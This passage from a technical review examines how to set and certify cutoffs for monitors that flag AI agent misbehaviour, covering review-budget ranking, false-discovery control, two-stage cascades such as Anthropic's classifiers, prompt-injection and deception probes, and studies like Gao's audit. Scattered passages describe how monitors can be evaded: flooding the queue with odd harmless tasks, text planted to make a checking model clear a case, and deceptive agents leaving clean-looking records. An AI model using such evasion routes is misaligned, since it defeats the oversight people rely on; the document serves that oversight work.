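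A daily ranking also gives no guarantee about the false-positive rate. The reviewers can't receive more than 100 false flags a day, but on a day without any misbehaviour all 100 flags are false. How unusual a task must be to reach them depends on the other tasks that day. They read the top 0.1% on an ordinary day and the top 1% on a public holiday with 10,000 tasks, so a trajectory that would go unread on an ordinary day might be reviewed on a holiday.

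Surges are a more serious problem. Suppose 500 harmless conversations in a new language arrive in one day and outscore everything else. They take all 100 places, and the reviewers see no misbehaviour. A fixed cutoff would produce far too many flags, but the real cases would be among them. An attacker who knew about the ranking could create a surge deliberately by submitting 100 strange but harmless tasks. The team can reduce this risk by limiting how many places one customer, language or scheduled job can take. With a limit of ten, the 500 conversations leave 90 places for everything else. If a customer's agents are misbehaving, ten examples should be enough for somebody to notice.

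The company could also combine the two methods. It could set a stricter fixed cutoff that produces an average of 50 flags a day, act on those at once, and fill the remaining review places each evening with the highest scores below the cutoff. The number of flags above the cutoff would almost never exceed 100 in a day if they were independent, and would do so on only about 1.4% of days if they came in related groups of ten.

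### Limiting the share of false flags

Neither method controls what fraction of the queue is worth reading. The false discovery rate does. If a batch produces $R$ flags, of which $V$ are normal tasks, it is the expected value of

$$\frac{V}{\max(1, R)}$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this below a chosen limit $q$. For a batch of $m$ tasks:

1. Compute each task's conformal p-value, its rank among the calibration scores expressed as a fraction.
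2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $r$ for which $p_{(r)} \le rq/m$.
4. Flag the $r$ tasks with the smallest p-values. If no $r$ qualifies, flag nothing.

The condition in step 3 compares the number of tasks with small p-values to the number expected by chance. If most of the $m$ tasks are normal, about $m\,p$ normal tasks will have a p-value of $p$ or less by chance. If $r$ tasks in total have p-values that small, the share of false alarms among them is roughly $m\,p/r$. The procedure flags as many tasks as it can while keeping this estimate at or below $q$.

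The procedure needs many calibration tasks when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the company wants at most half its flags to be false. To flag 10 of 100,000 tasks, the procedure needs ten p-values no larger than 10 × 0.5/100,000, or 0.00005. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration tasks, so the company needs at least 19,999 of them. To flag a single task, it would need at least 199,999.

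Even with 19,999 calibration tasks, all ten flagged tasks must outscore every calibration task. About five normal tasks a day will do that by chance, so about five of the company's ten misbehaving tasks must do it too. That requires a detection rate of 50% at a false-positive rate of 0.005%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 200 times as high. With a detector like that, the procedure would probably flag nothing on most days, and the misbehaving tasks would go unreviewed.

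Loosening the limit on the share of false flags restores the flags. The fixed cutoff that produces 76 false flags and eight real ones has a false share of about 90%. A 90% limit would produce roughly the same queue on an average day, so the procedure would add little to the fixed cutoff.

The limit also applies to an average over batches, in which a day without flags counts as zero. On a day with no misbehaviour every flag is false, and a 50% limit still permits at least one flag on up to half of such days. So on days when reviewers receive flags, much more than half of those flags may be false.

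The procedure tests whether a task comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, not whether the agent misbehaved. Flagging any of the 500 harmless conversations in a new language therefore counts as a correct discovery. These flags also increase $r$, which relaxes the condition for every other task. If all 500 conversations have very small p-values, the procedure flags about 1,000 tasks, ten times the review budget. About half of the flagged tasks are ordinary ones from the calibration distribution, which is the proportion of false flags that the limit allows.

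### Why one calibration set can serve the whole batch

Every p-value in a batch depends on the same calibration scores, so if those scores happen to be low, all the p-values come out too small. Bates and colleagues show that any two normal tasks' p-values have a correlation of only $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration scores, but that these small correlations add up over a large batch and affect some methods. For example, Fisher's combination test pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, the test's false-alarm rate is about 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

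Benjamini–Hochberg survives because the dependence is positive. When one normal task's p-value is larger, the others tend to be larger too, so the procedure tends to make fewer flags. To see why this is enough, take one normal task $i$ and write $c_r = rq/m$ for the largest p-value allowed with $r$ flags. The task's contribution to the false discovery rate is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{1}{r}\Pr(p_i \le c_r,\, R = r) \;\le\; \frac{q}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \Pr(R = r \mid p_i \le c_r)$$

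The inequality holds because a normal task has a p-value of $c_r$ or less with probability at most $c_r$. Each term in the right-hand sum equals

$$\Pr(R \le r \mid p_i \le c_r) - \Pr(R \le r-1 \mid p_i \le c_r)$$

Under positive dependence, replacing $c_r$ with the smaller $c_{r-1}$ in the second probability can only lower that probability, and so can only increase the sum. Neighbouring terms then cancel, and the sum is at most 1. Each normal task therefore contributes at most $q/m$, and together they contribute at most $q$ times the share of normal tasks.

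Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved that this kind of positive dependence is enough. Bates and colleagues then proved that conformal p-values have it when scores are continuous and normal tasks are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The result still holds if misbehaving tasks depend on each other, as in a coordinated attack, but several hundred near-identical runs of a harmless job could invalidate it.

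The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested it on seven standard outlier-detection datasets with an isolation forest, a detector that learns from normal examples only. They limited the false share to 20% and repeated each test with many random choices of fitting and calibration data. The 90th percentile in the table is the false share that only a tenth of those choices exceeded. The last column shows detection after they enlarged the p-values to obtain 90% confidence for the calibration set in use.

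| Dataset | Average false share | 90th percentile of false share | Outliers detected | Detected with enlarged p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
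| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average share of alarms that were false exceeded the limit on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points, while the share of true cases detected ranged from none to almost all. Requiring extra confidence reduced detection only slightly on the easy datasets but removed most of it on the digits.

These tests were much easier than monitoring an agent's traffic, because outliers made up 10% of every test set, a thousand times the example company's base rate. In a batch of 2,000 with a 20% limit, 100 examples can be flagged if their p-values are 1% or less, which is possible with only 99 calibration examples. The tests also used Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal examples and loosens the limit accordingly, but this changes almost nothing when 99.99% of tasks are normal.

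### Online versions for streams

Like the top 100, Benjamini–Hochberg needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. Online procedures decide on each task as it arrives, using a p-value threshold set in advance from earlier results only. In one common design, the sum of all the thresholds so far must not exceed $q$ times the number of flags so far, or $q$ if there are no flags yet. Each flag after the first raises this limit by $q$, which allows higher thresholds for later tasks.

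With a 50% limit and ten flags a day, the thresholds for 100,000 tasks can add up to at most 5, an average of 0.00005. The batch calculation gave the same figure, so acting immediately doesn't make rare misbehaviour any easier to flag. A long stretch without flags makes it harder, because the remaining thresholds have to shrink. Once they fall below $1/(n+1)$, even the most extreme score can't trigger an alarm.

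The usual proofs for these procedures require each p-value to remain valid whatever the earlier ones were. Ordinary conformal p-values don't, because earlier results partly reveal whether the calibration scores are unusually high or low. The enlarged p-values from Bates and colleagues should work, since they are valid and independent for most calibration sets. But at 90% confidence, the smallest possible enlarged p-value is about 4.6 times the smallest ordinary one, so an average threshold of 0.00005 would need about 92,000 calibration tasks.

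### A second check before the reviewers

The fourth approach lets the activation detector flag far too many tasks and sends them to a slower, more accurate check, usually a language model that reads the text. People see only what both stages flag. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the two scores and $t_1$ and $t_2$ their cutoffs. By the definition of conditional probability, the combined false-positive rate is

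$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr(S_1 > t_1 \mid \text{normal}) \times \Pr(S_2 > t_2 \mid \text{normal},\, S_1 > t_1)$$

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of normal tasks, or about 5,000 a day. To stay within the company's limit of 0.076%, the second stage can flag about 1.5% of those.

The second factor is the rate at which the second stage flags normal tasks that the first stage has already flagged. An estimate based on all normal tasks can be badly wrong, because a probe and a language model may well both flag the same harmless task, such as a discussion of malware. If the second stage flags 1.5% of all normal tasks, reviewers get 76 false flags a day when the two stages err independently, but about 1,500 when every normal task that the second stage flags is also among the first stage's 5,000.

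Calibrating the second stage on its own limits false alarms, because the cascade can't flag more normal tasks than either stage alone. If the team sets the second stage to flag 0.076% of all normal tasks, the cascade will stay within the budget on average. But if the two checks mostly disagree, reviewers will have very little to read, and the company will miss cases it could have caught.

Calibrating the cascade as one detector is simpler. The team first fixes $t_1$ using other data. It then gives each calibration task its second-stage score if the first stage flags it, and a score of minus infinity if not. Setting $t_2$ to the $k$-th highest of these scores gives the same guarantee as for a single detector. With 10,000 calibration tasks, the second stage reads only about 500 of them, and the cutoff is again the seventh-highest score. The cascade reduces computation, but it needs as much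 calibration data as a single detector because the final limit is still 0.076% of all normal tasks.

Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage catches nine of ten real cases and the second keeps eight of those nine, the final detection rate is 80%. The second stage can't recover cases the first one missed, so the first cutoff should be loose. The second stage can also discard real cases unnoticed, as the untested filter in Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agent might have done. Test cases of misbehaviour should therefore enter before the first stage, so that they check the whole process.

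### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has tested cascades on its own traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe systems that stop the company's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper focuses mainly on jailbreaks that work on many different questions.

In their first cascade, both stages were language models fine-tuned to classify exchanges between a user and Claude. They set the first cutoff so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. They set the second cutoff so that this classifier, used alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because this is the independent calibration described above, the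 full cascade flags at most 0.1% of WildChat and may flag less.

The production version replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score exceeds its cutoff, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe's raw score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Every escalated exchange already has a high probe score, and the rest have no classifier score, so a cutoff for the final score has to be based on escalated exchanges alone.

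Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The table compares the computation that each system adds and the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses:

| System | Added computation (older system = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
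|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small text classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, estimates that the production version would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the newer system's rate is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the older system's 0.019.

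The probe probably helps because it makes different mistakes from the text classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with the large text classifier's scores than the other text classifier's did, and averaging the probe's scores with the large classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but a second stage can correct this kind of error.

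The 0.05% rate is per query, so a task with 20 queries could have a rate of up to 1%. If each of the example company's 100,000 daily units were a single query, the rate would suit it, producing about 50 flags a day. Anthropic presents the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it covers all production queries, including any real attacks. The system's final action is to refuse the request, which needs no reviewer time, so the designers have to weigh refusals against user annoyance rather than a review budget.

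### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues arranged their cascade differently. Their probe for cyberattack requests has two cutoffs. A prompt below the lower one passes, a prompt above the upper one counts as an attack straight away, and only the band in between goes to a language model. The false-positive rate is then a sum:

$$\Pr(S_1 \ge t_{\text{high}}) + \Pr(t_{\text{low}} < S_1 < t_{\text{high}}) \times \Pr(\text{model flags} \mid \text{middle band})$$

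with every probability taken over normal prompts. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error on the test data was lower than Flash's own, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also found the best settings by comparing results on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

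The cutoffs were chosen to minimise a weighted sum of validation errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they don't cap the false-alarm rate. On its own, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts in the test data and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. At the example company, even 0.7% would mean 700 false flags a day.

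For a review queue, the upper cutoff removes much of the benefit of a second check, because the highest-scoring cases skip it and may include unusual but harmless tasks, such as a surge of conversations in a new language. One reason to keep the cutoff is that a language model checking an agent's work also reads any text an attacker has planted there, which might cause it to clear a real case. The company could send very high-scoring cases directly to reviewers but limit them to, say, 20 of the 100 daily places. As with Anthropic's cascade, flags are meant to trigger an automatic response, such as blocking the request, so these results don't show how well people would handle the flagged cases.

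### Whether the highest score should come first

All four approaches rank tasks by suspicion. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested how well such a ranking allocates a fixed review budget, using questions about company filings. A linear probe on the hidden states of three open models predicted which of their numerical answers were wrong, and an automatic grader checked the answers. The main alternative to the probe was asking the model whether its answer was correct.

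With review limited to 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, the probe's ranking caught 45% of the errors, compared with 37% for the model's own judgement and 20% for a random choice. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only about 66% of the errors. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe caught 44%, compared with 32%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and a combination of the model's confidence signals each caught 38%.

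The gain was largest on the errors a reviewer would be least likely to suspect. Among Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that the model also gave in all eight repeated attempts, the probe's ranking caught 40%, compared with 23% for the model's own judgement. Wang also tried reserving part of the budget for visibly uncertain answers before using the probe, but this gave no reliable improvement at the 20% budget. The probes did not transfer well between two sets of financial questions, so a team would have to retrain them for each kind of task. Errors were also so common that about two-thirds of the answers reviewed for Qwen3-8B were wrong, whereas the company's reviewers can expect only eight real cases in 84.

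A good ranking by risk may still not be the best order for review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk of error} \times \text{chance that review can fix it} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

This extends the cost-based rule for opening a flag, which treated every case as equally harmful and equally easy to recognise.

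The test used 720 answers, half of them deliberately corrupted, and a budget of 144 reviews. Almost all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong, but fixed rules could repair about 102 of the errors selected by value and only about 43 of those selected by risk. Ranking by value therefore left 71.6% of all the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk.

The result depends heavily on how Park and colleagues built the test. They assigned the chances of repair and the severities by hand for each type of error, and no human reviewers took part. Raising the two ratings behind each chance of repair by 0.2 removed the advantage. The value ranking also left more severe errors unread. In one run it selected 93% of the altered numbers, which are easy to correct, but none of the claims that went beyond the evidence, which Park and colleagues had rated twice as severe.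 A misbehaviour monitor with the same bias would rank minor, obvious faults above subtle deception.

The principle still applies to agents, mainly because of timing. Suppose one flag has a 4% chance of being real, but the agent has already finished, so a review could prevent only a tenth of a \$10,000 loss. A second flag has a 1% chance of being real, but the agent is still waiting to make a payment, so a review could prevent nine-tenths of a loss of the same size. The expected saving is \$40 for the first flag and \$90 for the second, so the second should be reviewed first, even though it is less likely to be real.

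A team can't calculate this for every flag, since suspicion scores are rarely true probabilities, but it can give tasks with a pending, irreversible action their own cutoff. If these make up 5,000 of the company's 100,000 daily tasks and receive 30 of the 100 review places, their permitted false-alarm rate is about 0.6%, compared with 0.07% for the rest. The looser limit also requires fewer calibration tasks, about 500 for 95% confidence instead of about 4,000.

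## What certified cutoffs detected in tests on agents

A limit on false alarms leaves open how much misbehaviour a detector catches, and only experiments can show that. Gao ran four of them with activation detectors:

| Test | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Normal units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input to a model is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
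| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | One attack scenario, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail a task in SuiteCRM, a customer-records application | One task template | 23 |

Only the last two involve agents. The high-stakes inputs come from McKenzie and colleagues' collection.

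Gao compared three monitors in each test. The text monitor used only what a reader of the transcript could see, the activation monitor was a probe on hidden states, and the joint monitor combined their scores. In the test on high-stakes inputs, the text monitor was a simple classifier based on words. In the other tests, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

Gao used separate data for fitting, calibration and testing, and fixed the layer, the pooling rule and every other design choice before calibrating. He set each cutoff to give 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate was at most 5% or 10%, then applied it unchanged to the test data. No monitor detected at least 80% of positive cases at both limits, the minimum he had set in advance for a useful monitor.

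| Test | Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: false-positive rate | 5% limit: detection | 10% limit: false-positive rate | 10% limit: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| | Activation | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Activation | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
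| | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activation, last token | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activation, average over the request | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | no cutoff | – | no cutoff | – |
| | Activation | 0.874 | no cutoff | – | no cutoff | – |
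| | Joint | 0.871 | no cutoff | – | no cutoff | – |

Even the 5% limit is about 66 times the example company's 0.076%. Gao could not have tested a limit close to the company's, because with 372 normal units the lowest rate he could certify at 95% confidence is about 0.8%.

### High-stakes inputs and refusals

The cutoffs for high-stakes inputs were much stricter than the 5% limit required. With only 69 normal inputs, Gao had to set each cutoff at the highest score among them, which gives an average false-positive rate of 1.4%. The joint monitor's actual rate was 0.7%, so its 64% detection rate is more impressive than the same rate would be at 5% false positives. A larger calibration set would have allowed a lower cutoff and probably more detection, though the test can't show whether detection would have reached 80%.

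For refusals, more calibration data would not have been enough. Gao also tried ordinary cutoffs for the activation monitor, without the margin needed for 95% confidence. At the 10% limit, detection rose to 81.3%, but the false-positive rate was 11.4%. At the 5% limit, detection was still only 74.8%, because too many requests that the model went on to refuse scored in the same range as normal ones.

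In the published split of the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training set, and 52 of those are in the part that Gao used for calibration. On the other 762 requests, the joint monitor detected about 71% at the 5% limit with a false-positive rate of 2.1%, so the overlap made little difference.

### AgentDojo

In this test, the monitor read the first request to the model after the planted instruction arrived, and predicted whether the model would carry out that instruction in the rest of the run. A scenario counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the cutoff, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 test scenarios that reached this point, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, with 31 in both groups. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 scenarios with an unsafe attempt, so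 he labels the evidence insufficient.

The main activation monitor's cutoff for the 10% limit was the fifth-highest of 100 normal scores, which should give a false-positive rate of about 5% on average. The monitor flagged 14 of the 75 safe scenarios, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test scenarios were independent draws from the same distribution, it would flag 14 or more only 0.17% of the time. Gao concludes that the two sets differed. The text monitor's rate was about as far off, at 20.0%, so the problem wasn't specific to hidden states.

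The scenarios may not have been independent, though. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) divided AgentDojo into 96 groups, one for each user task. Gao's three sets contain 583 scenarios, so most user tasks must have several. He kept each user task within one set, which prevents leaks between sets, but it also means 100 calibration scenarios provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. The excess false alarms could therefore be partly due to chance in which user tasks landed in which set. In either case, the conditions for the certificate did not hold, and a team relying on it would have received almost twice the permitted false alarms.

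The secondary activation monitor averaged the hidden states over the whole request. It had the highest AUROC on AgentDojo, 0.922, so a team that chose its monitor by AUROC would have picked it, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe scenarios at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while detection counts whole scenarios. A scenario's highest safe score is usually higher than a single attempt's score, which raises the cutoff.

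AgentDojo has four suites of tasks, covering office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. At the 5% limit, every detection was in the Slack suite, so the monitors gave no protection in the other three. Both of the text monitor's false alarms were also in Slack, where it flagged 14.3% of normal scenarios, compared with 2.7% across all four suites. People using the agent for Slack would therefore have had most of the false alarms.

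### How the number of attempts changes the result

Gao repeated the AgentDojo analysis with fewer attempts per scenario, setting new cutoffs each time:

| Attempts per scenario | Unsafe scenarios | Text monitor: detection at 5% limit | Joint monitor: detection at 5% limit | Joint monitor: false-positive rate at 10% limit | Joint monitor: detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 35.7% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 64.3% |
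| 3 | 31 | 19.4% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 33 | 9.1% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 38 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

At the 5% limit, the text monitor did worse with every added attempt. More attempts raise the cutoff. They also give unsafe scenarios more chances to exceed it, but here the extra chances didn't make up for the higher cutoff.

When Gao used a single attempt at each scenario, the results varied widely with the attempt chosen. The ten attempts at a scenario differ only in the random seed that controls the model's choice of words, yet the joint monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% for one seed to 95.7% for another. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten seeds left enough normal scenarios to set a cutoff. With so few scenarios, the AgentDojo percentages are poor estimates of what a monitor would catch in a system that runs each task once.

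### ST-WebAgentBench

The dataset in this test was too small for calibration despite its many readings. The test set alone contained 2,237 readings from 173 runs, but the runs repeated a limited number of task templates. Gao counted each template as one independent unit, so more runs of the same templates would not have added units. That left 23 normal units for calibration, while certifying a cutoff requires 59 at the 5% limit and 29 at the 10% limit. The monitors therefore abstained, despite AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87.

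Gao worked alone, and the audit is small. Both agent tests used hidden states from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test used one kind of attack. He had seen earlier results on the high-stakes and refusal data before he analysed that data. He didn't measure what reviews or blocked tasks cost, so the audit can't show whether any of the monitors would be worth running. He warns that the four tests are not a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

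### What activations add to text

Activations did improve detection in two tests. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs by 26.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and of refusals by 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% limit, the gains fell to 7.6 points for high-stakes inputs, which could be due to chance, and 4.1 points for refusals.

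The refusal result is more convincing than the high-stakes one because its text monitor included forecasts from a much larger model than the monitored one. For high-stakes inputs, the text monitor used only words, and the activation monitor alone was not clearly better. Adding activations gave no improvement on AgentDojo.

A model's hidden states $A$ are a fixed function of all the text it has processed, $O$, so in principle they add no information about the outcome $Y$ once $O$ is known, which Gao writes as $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$. A probe can still beat a text classifier in practice, because the model has already interpreted much of the text. Recording one layer's hidden states added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight.

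Other comparisons have been less favourable to probes. Bhandari and Lingthep trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them on runs that included attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Gao used, the probe's AUROC under prompt injection was 0.642, compared with 0.819 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token of the tool call. Only six of the 72 differences they tested across three models were statistically significant after correction, but all six favoured the simple measures. The probes were trained on only about 1,000 examples across the three models, and Bhandari and Lingthep did not test detection at a fixed false-positive rate. *Telling FIBS*, a study of probes for sabotage and deception, also describes earlier comparisons between probes and text-based monitors as mixed.

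### Training for low false-positive rates

Ordinary training tries to separate all normal examples from all positive ones, including the many normal examples that score far below any usable cutoff. The partial AUC measures ranking only in the range that matters. For false-positive rates up to $\beta$, it is

$$\mathrm{pAUC}(\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\beta} \mathrm{TPR}(u)\,du$$

The partial AUC is estimated by taking the share $\beta$ of normal examples with the highest scores and counting how often a positive example outscores one of them. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends this measure where false alarms do harm, for example by leading to unnecessary biopsies. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) trains a detector on it directly, so that the detector learns from the hardest normal examples and ignores the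 easy ones. However, according to *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025), the partial AUC is harder to optimise than the full AUC, partly because the step that selects the hardest examples isn't differentiable.

Gao's exploratory refusal probe was trained this way for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell, but it detected more at the 10% limit, and its false-positive rate dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. The version trained for rates up to 5% cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because a narrower range leaves fewer normal examples to learn from. At the example company's limit, only about one normal task in 1,300 would count, so this training would need a very large set of normal tasks.

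He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the training in another way. Their probes watch for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier version averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, and its training relied mostly on the highest-scoring windows. A few technical terms in a harmless biology question could therefore cause a false alarm. The new version trains on the average of the $K = 8$ highest windows:

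$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average score of the window ending at token $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest windows. For harmless examples, training also penalises variation among the high-scoring windows, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying the same penalty to harmful examples made detection worse, because real evidence can appear in several places.

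At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised detection by 35.55% relative to strong earlier streaming probes, one of which already had an AUROC of 0.974. A relative gain doesn't show how many harmful requests the probe still misses. He and colleagues also set the 1% cutoff using the normal examples in each test set, so the false-positive rate was 1% by construction and the experiment could not reveal a mismatch like the one on AgentDojo. On general high-stakes conversations, which were much shorter, the improvement over the earlier probe was small and some other designs did slightly better.

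### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set the cutoff so that 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded it, and their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Most agents' work differs a lot from ordinary chat, so the same cutoff might flag much more than 1% of honest trajectories. In *Caught in the Act* (August 2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues reported that their best probes were more than 90% accurate at telling deceptive from honest arguments written by models with up to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy alone gives little information about false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest arguments, 90% accuracy could mean detecting 90% of the deceptive ones with 10% false alarms, or 80% with none.

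Boxo and colleagues also found that, depending on the model, between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in hidden-state space carried information about deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites such findings as a reason to use more flexible probes and more varied training data, since a probe trained on one kind of deception may miss others.

*AgentDecept* tested separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The agents were Gemini models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read, so *AgentDecept* replayed their transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's hidden states instead. A company could do the same with agents it rents from another firm, but it would have to run a second model.

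A combined detector, which raised an alarm when any of the three probes did, caught 7 of 39 deceptive trajectories at a 1% false-positive rate, 14 at 2% and 29 at 5%. The falsification probe alone caught more at 2% and 5%, probably because the two extra probes used up some of the permitted false alarms and forced stricter cutoffs. Adding a weak detector to a good one can therefore reduce detection when review capacity is fixed.

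### PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that reads only text, unlike activation-based detectors. It scores each step of an agent's run from the agent's actions and their results, and predicts whether the run is about to fail. The researchers calibrated a conformal cutoff on the highest score from each successful run, with a 10% limit on false alarms that holds on average rather than with 95% confidence. The table gives results for a monitor trained to recognise the last few steps before a failure, and excludes alarms at the final step.

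| Benchmark | Area under precision–recall curve | False-positive rate | Failed runs detected | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.836 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (dialogue with tools) | 0.699 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.591 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.556 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |

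The area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, was also a poor guide to detection. WebArena had the highest value but the lowest detection rate. Its value was high partly because about 30% of its readings were positive, compared with 7% to 9% on the other benchmarks, and a higher base rate raises this measure.

A method with a high detection rate can also raise its alarms too late for some uses. A much simpler method, based on counts of the tools used and their status messages, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks without exceeding the 10% limit. On average, only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. Such late alarms still help reviewers choose which finished runs to read, but they leave little time to halt an agent.

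These detection rates probably don't apply to misbehaviour. Failed runs often contain visible signs such as repeated tool errors, whereas an agent that deceives its user may leave a record that looks like a successful run.

Huang and colleagues also tried compressing the monitor into a small state machine that people could inspect. In one set of 48 such versions, 25 never raised an alarm, because successful runs reached the highest possible score so often that no usable cutoff could keep false alarms within the limit. Rounding also inflated both false alarms and detection in several versions. The conformal cutoff was the next number above a calibration score, but the original software stored numbers with too little precision to tell the two apart, so tied scores raised alarms.

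On τ²-Bench, the false-positive rate exceeded 10% in all 18 combinations of training seed and warning period. All 18 used the same 718 successful runs for calibration and the same 718 for testing, so they are weaker evidence of a fault than 18 independent results would be. Sampling error in the two sets gives the false-positive rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the average rates ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%.

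Every task in the PrefixGuard calibration and test sets also appeared in the training set, so the experiment measured performance on new runs of familiar tasks. Gao kept AgentDojo's user tasks separate, and false alarms there reached nearly twice the limit. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to task overlap alone, but a company that regularly gives its agents new kinds of work should test its cutoff on tasks absent from both the fitting and calibration sets.

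## Detecting when the cutoff no longer fits

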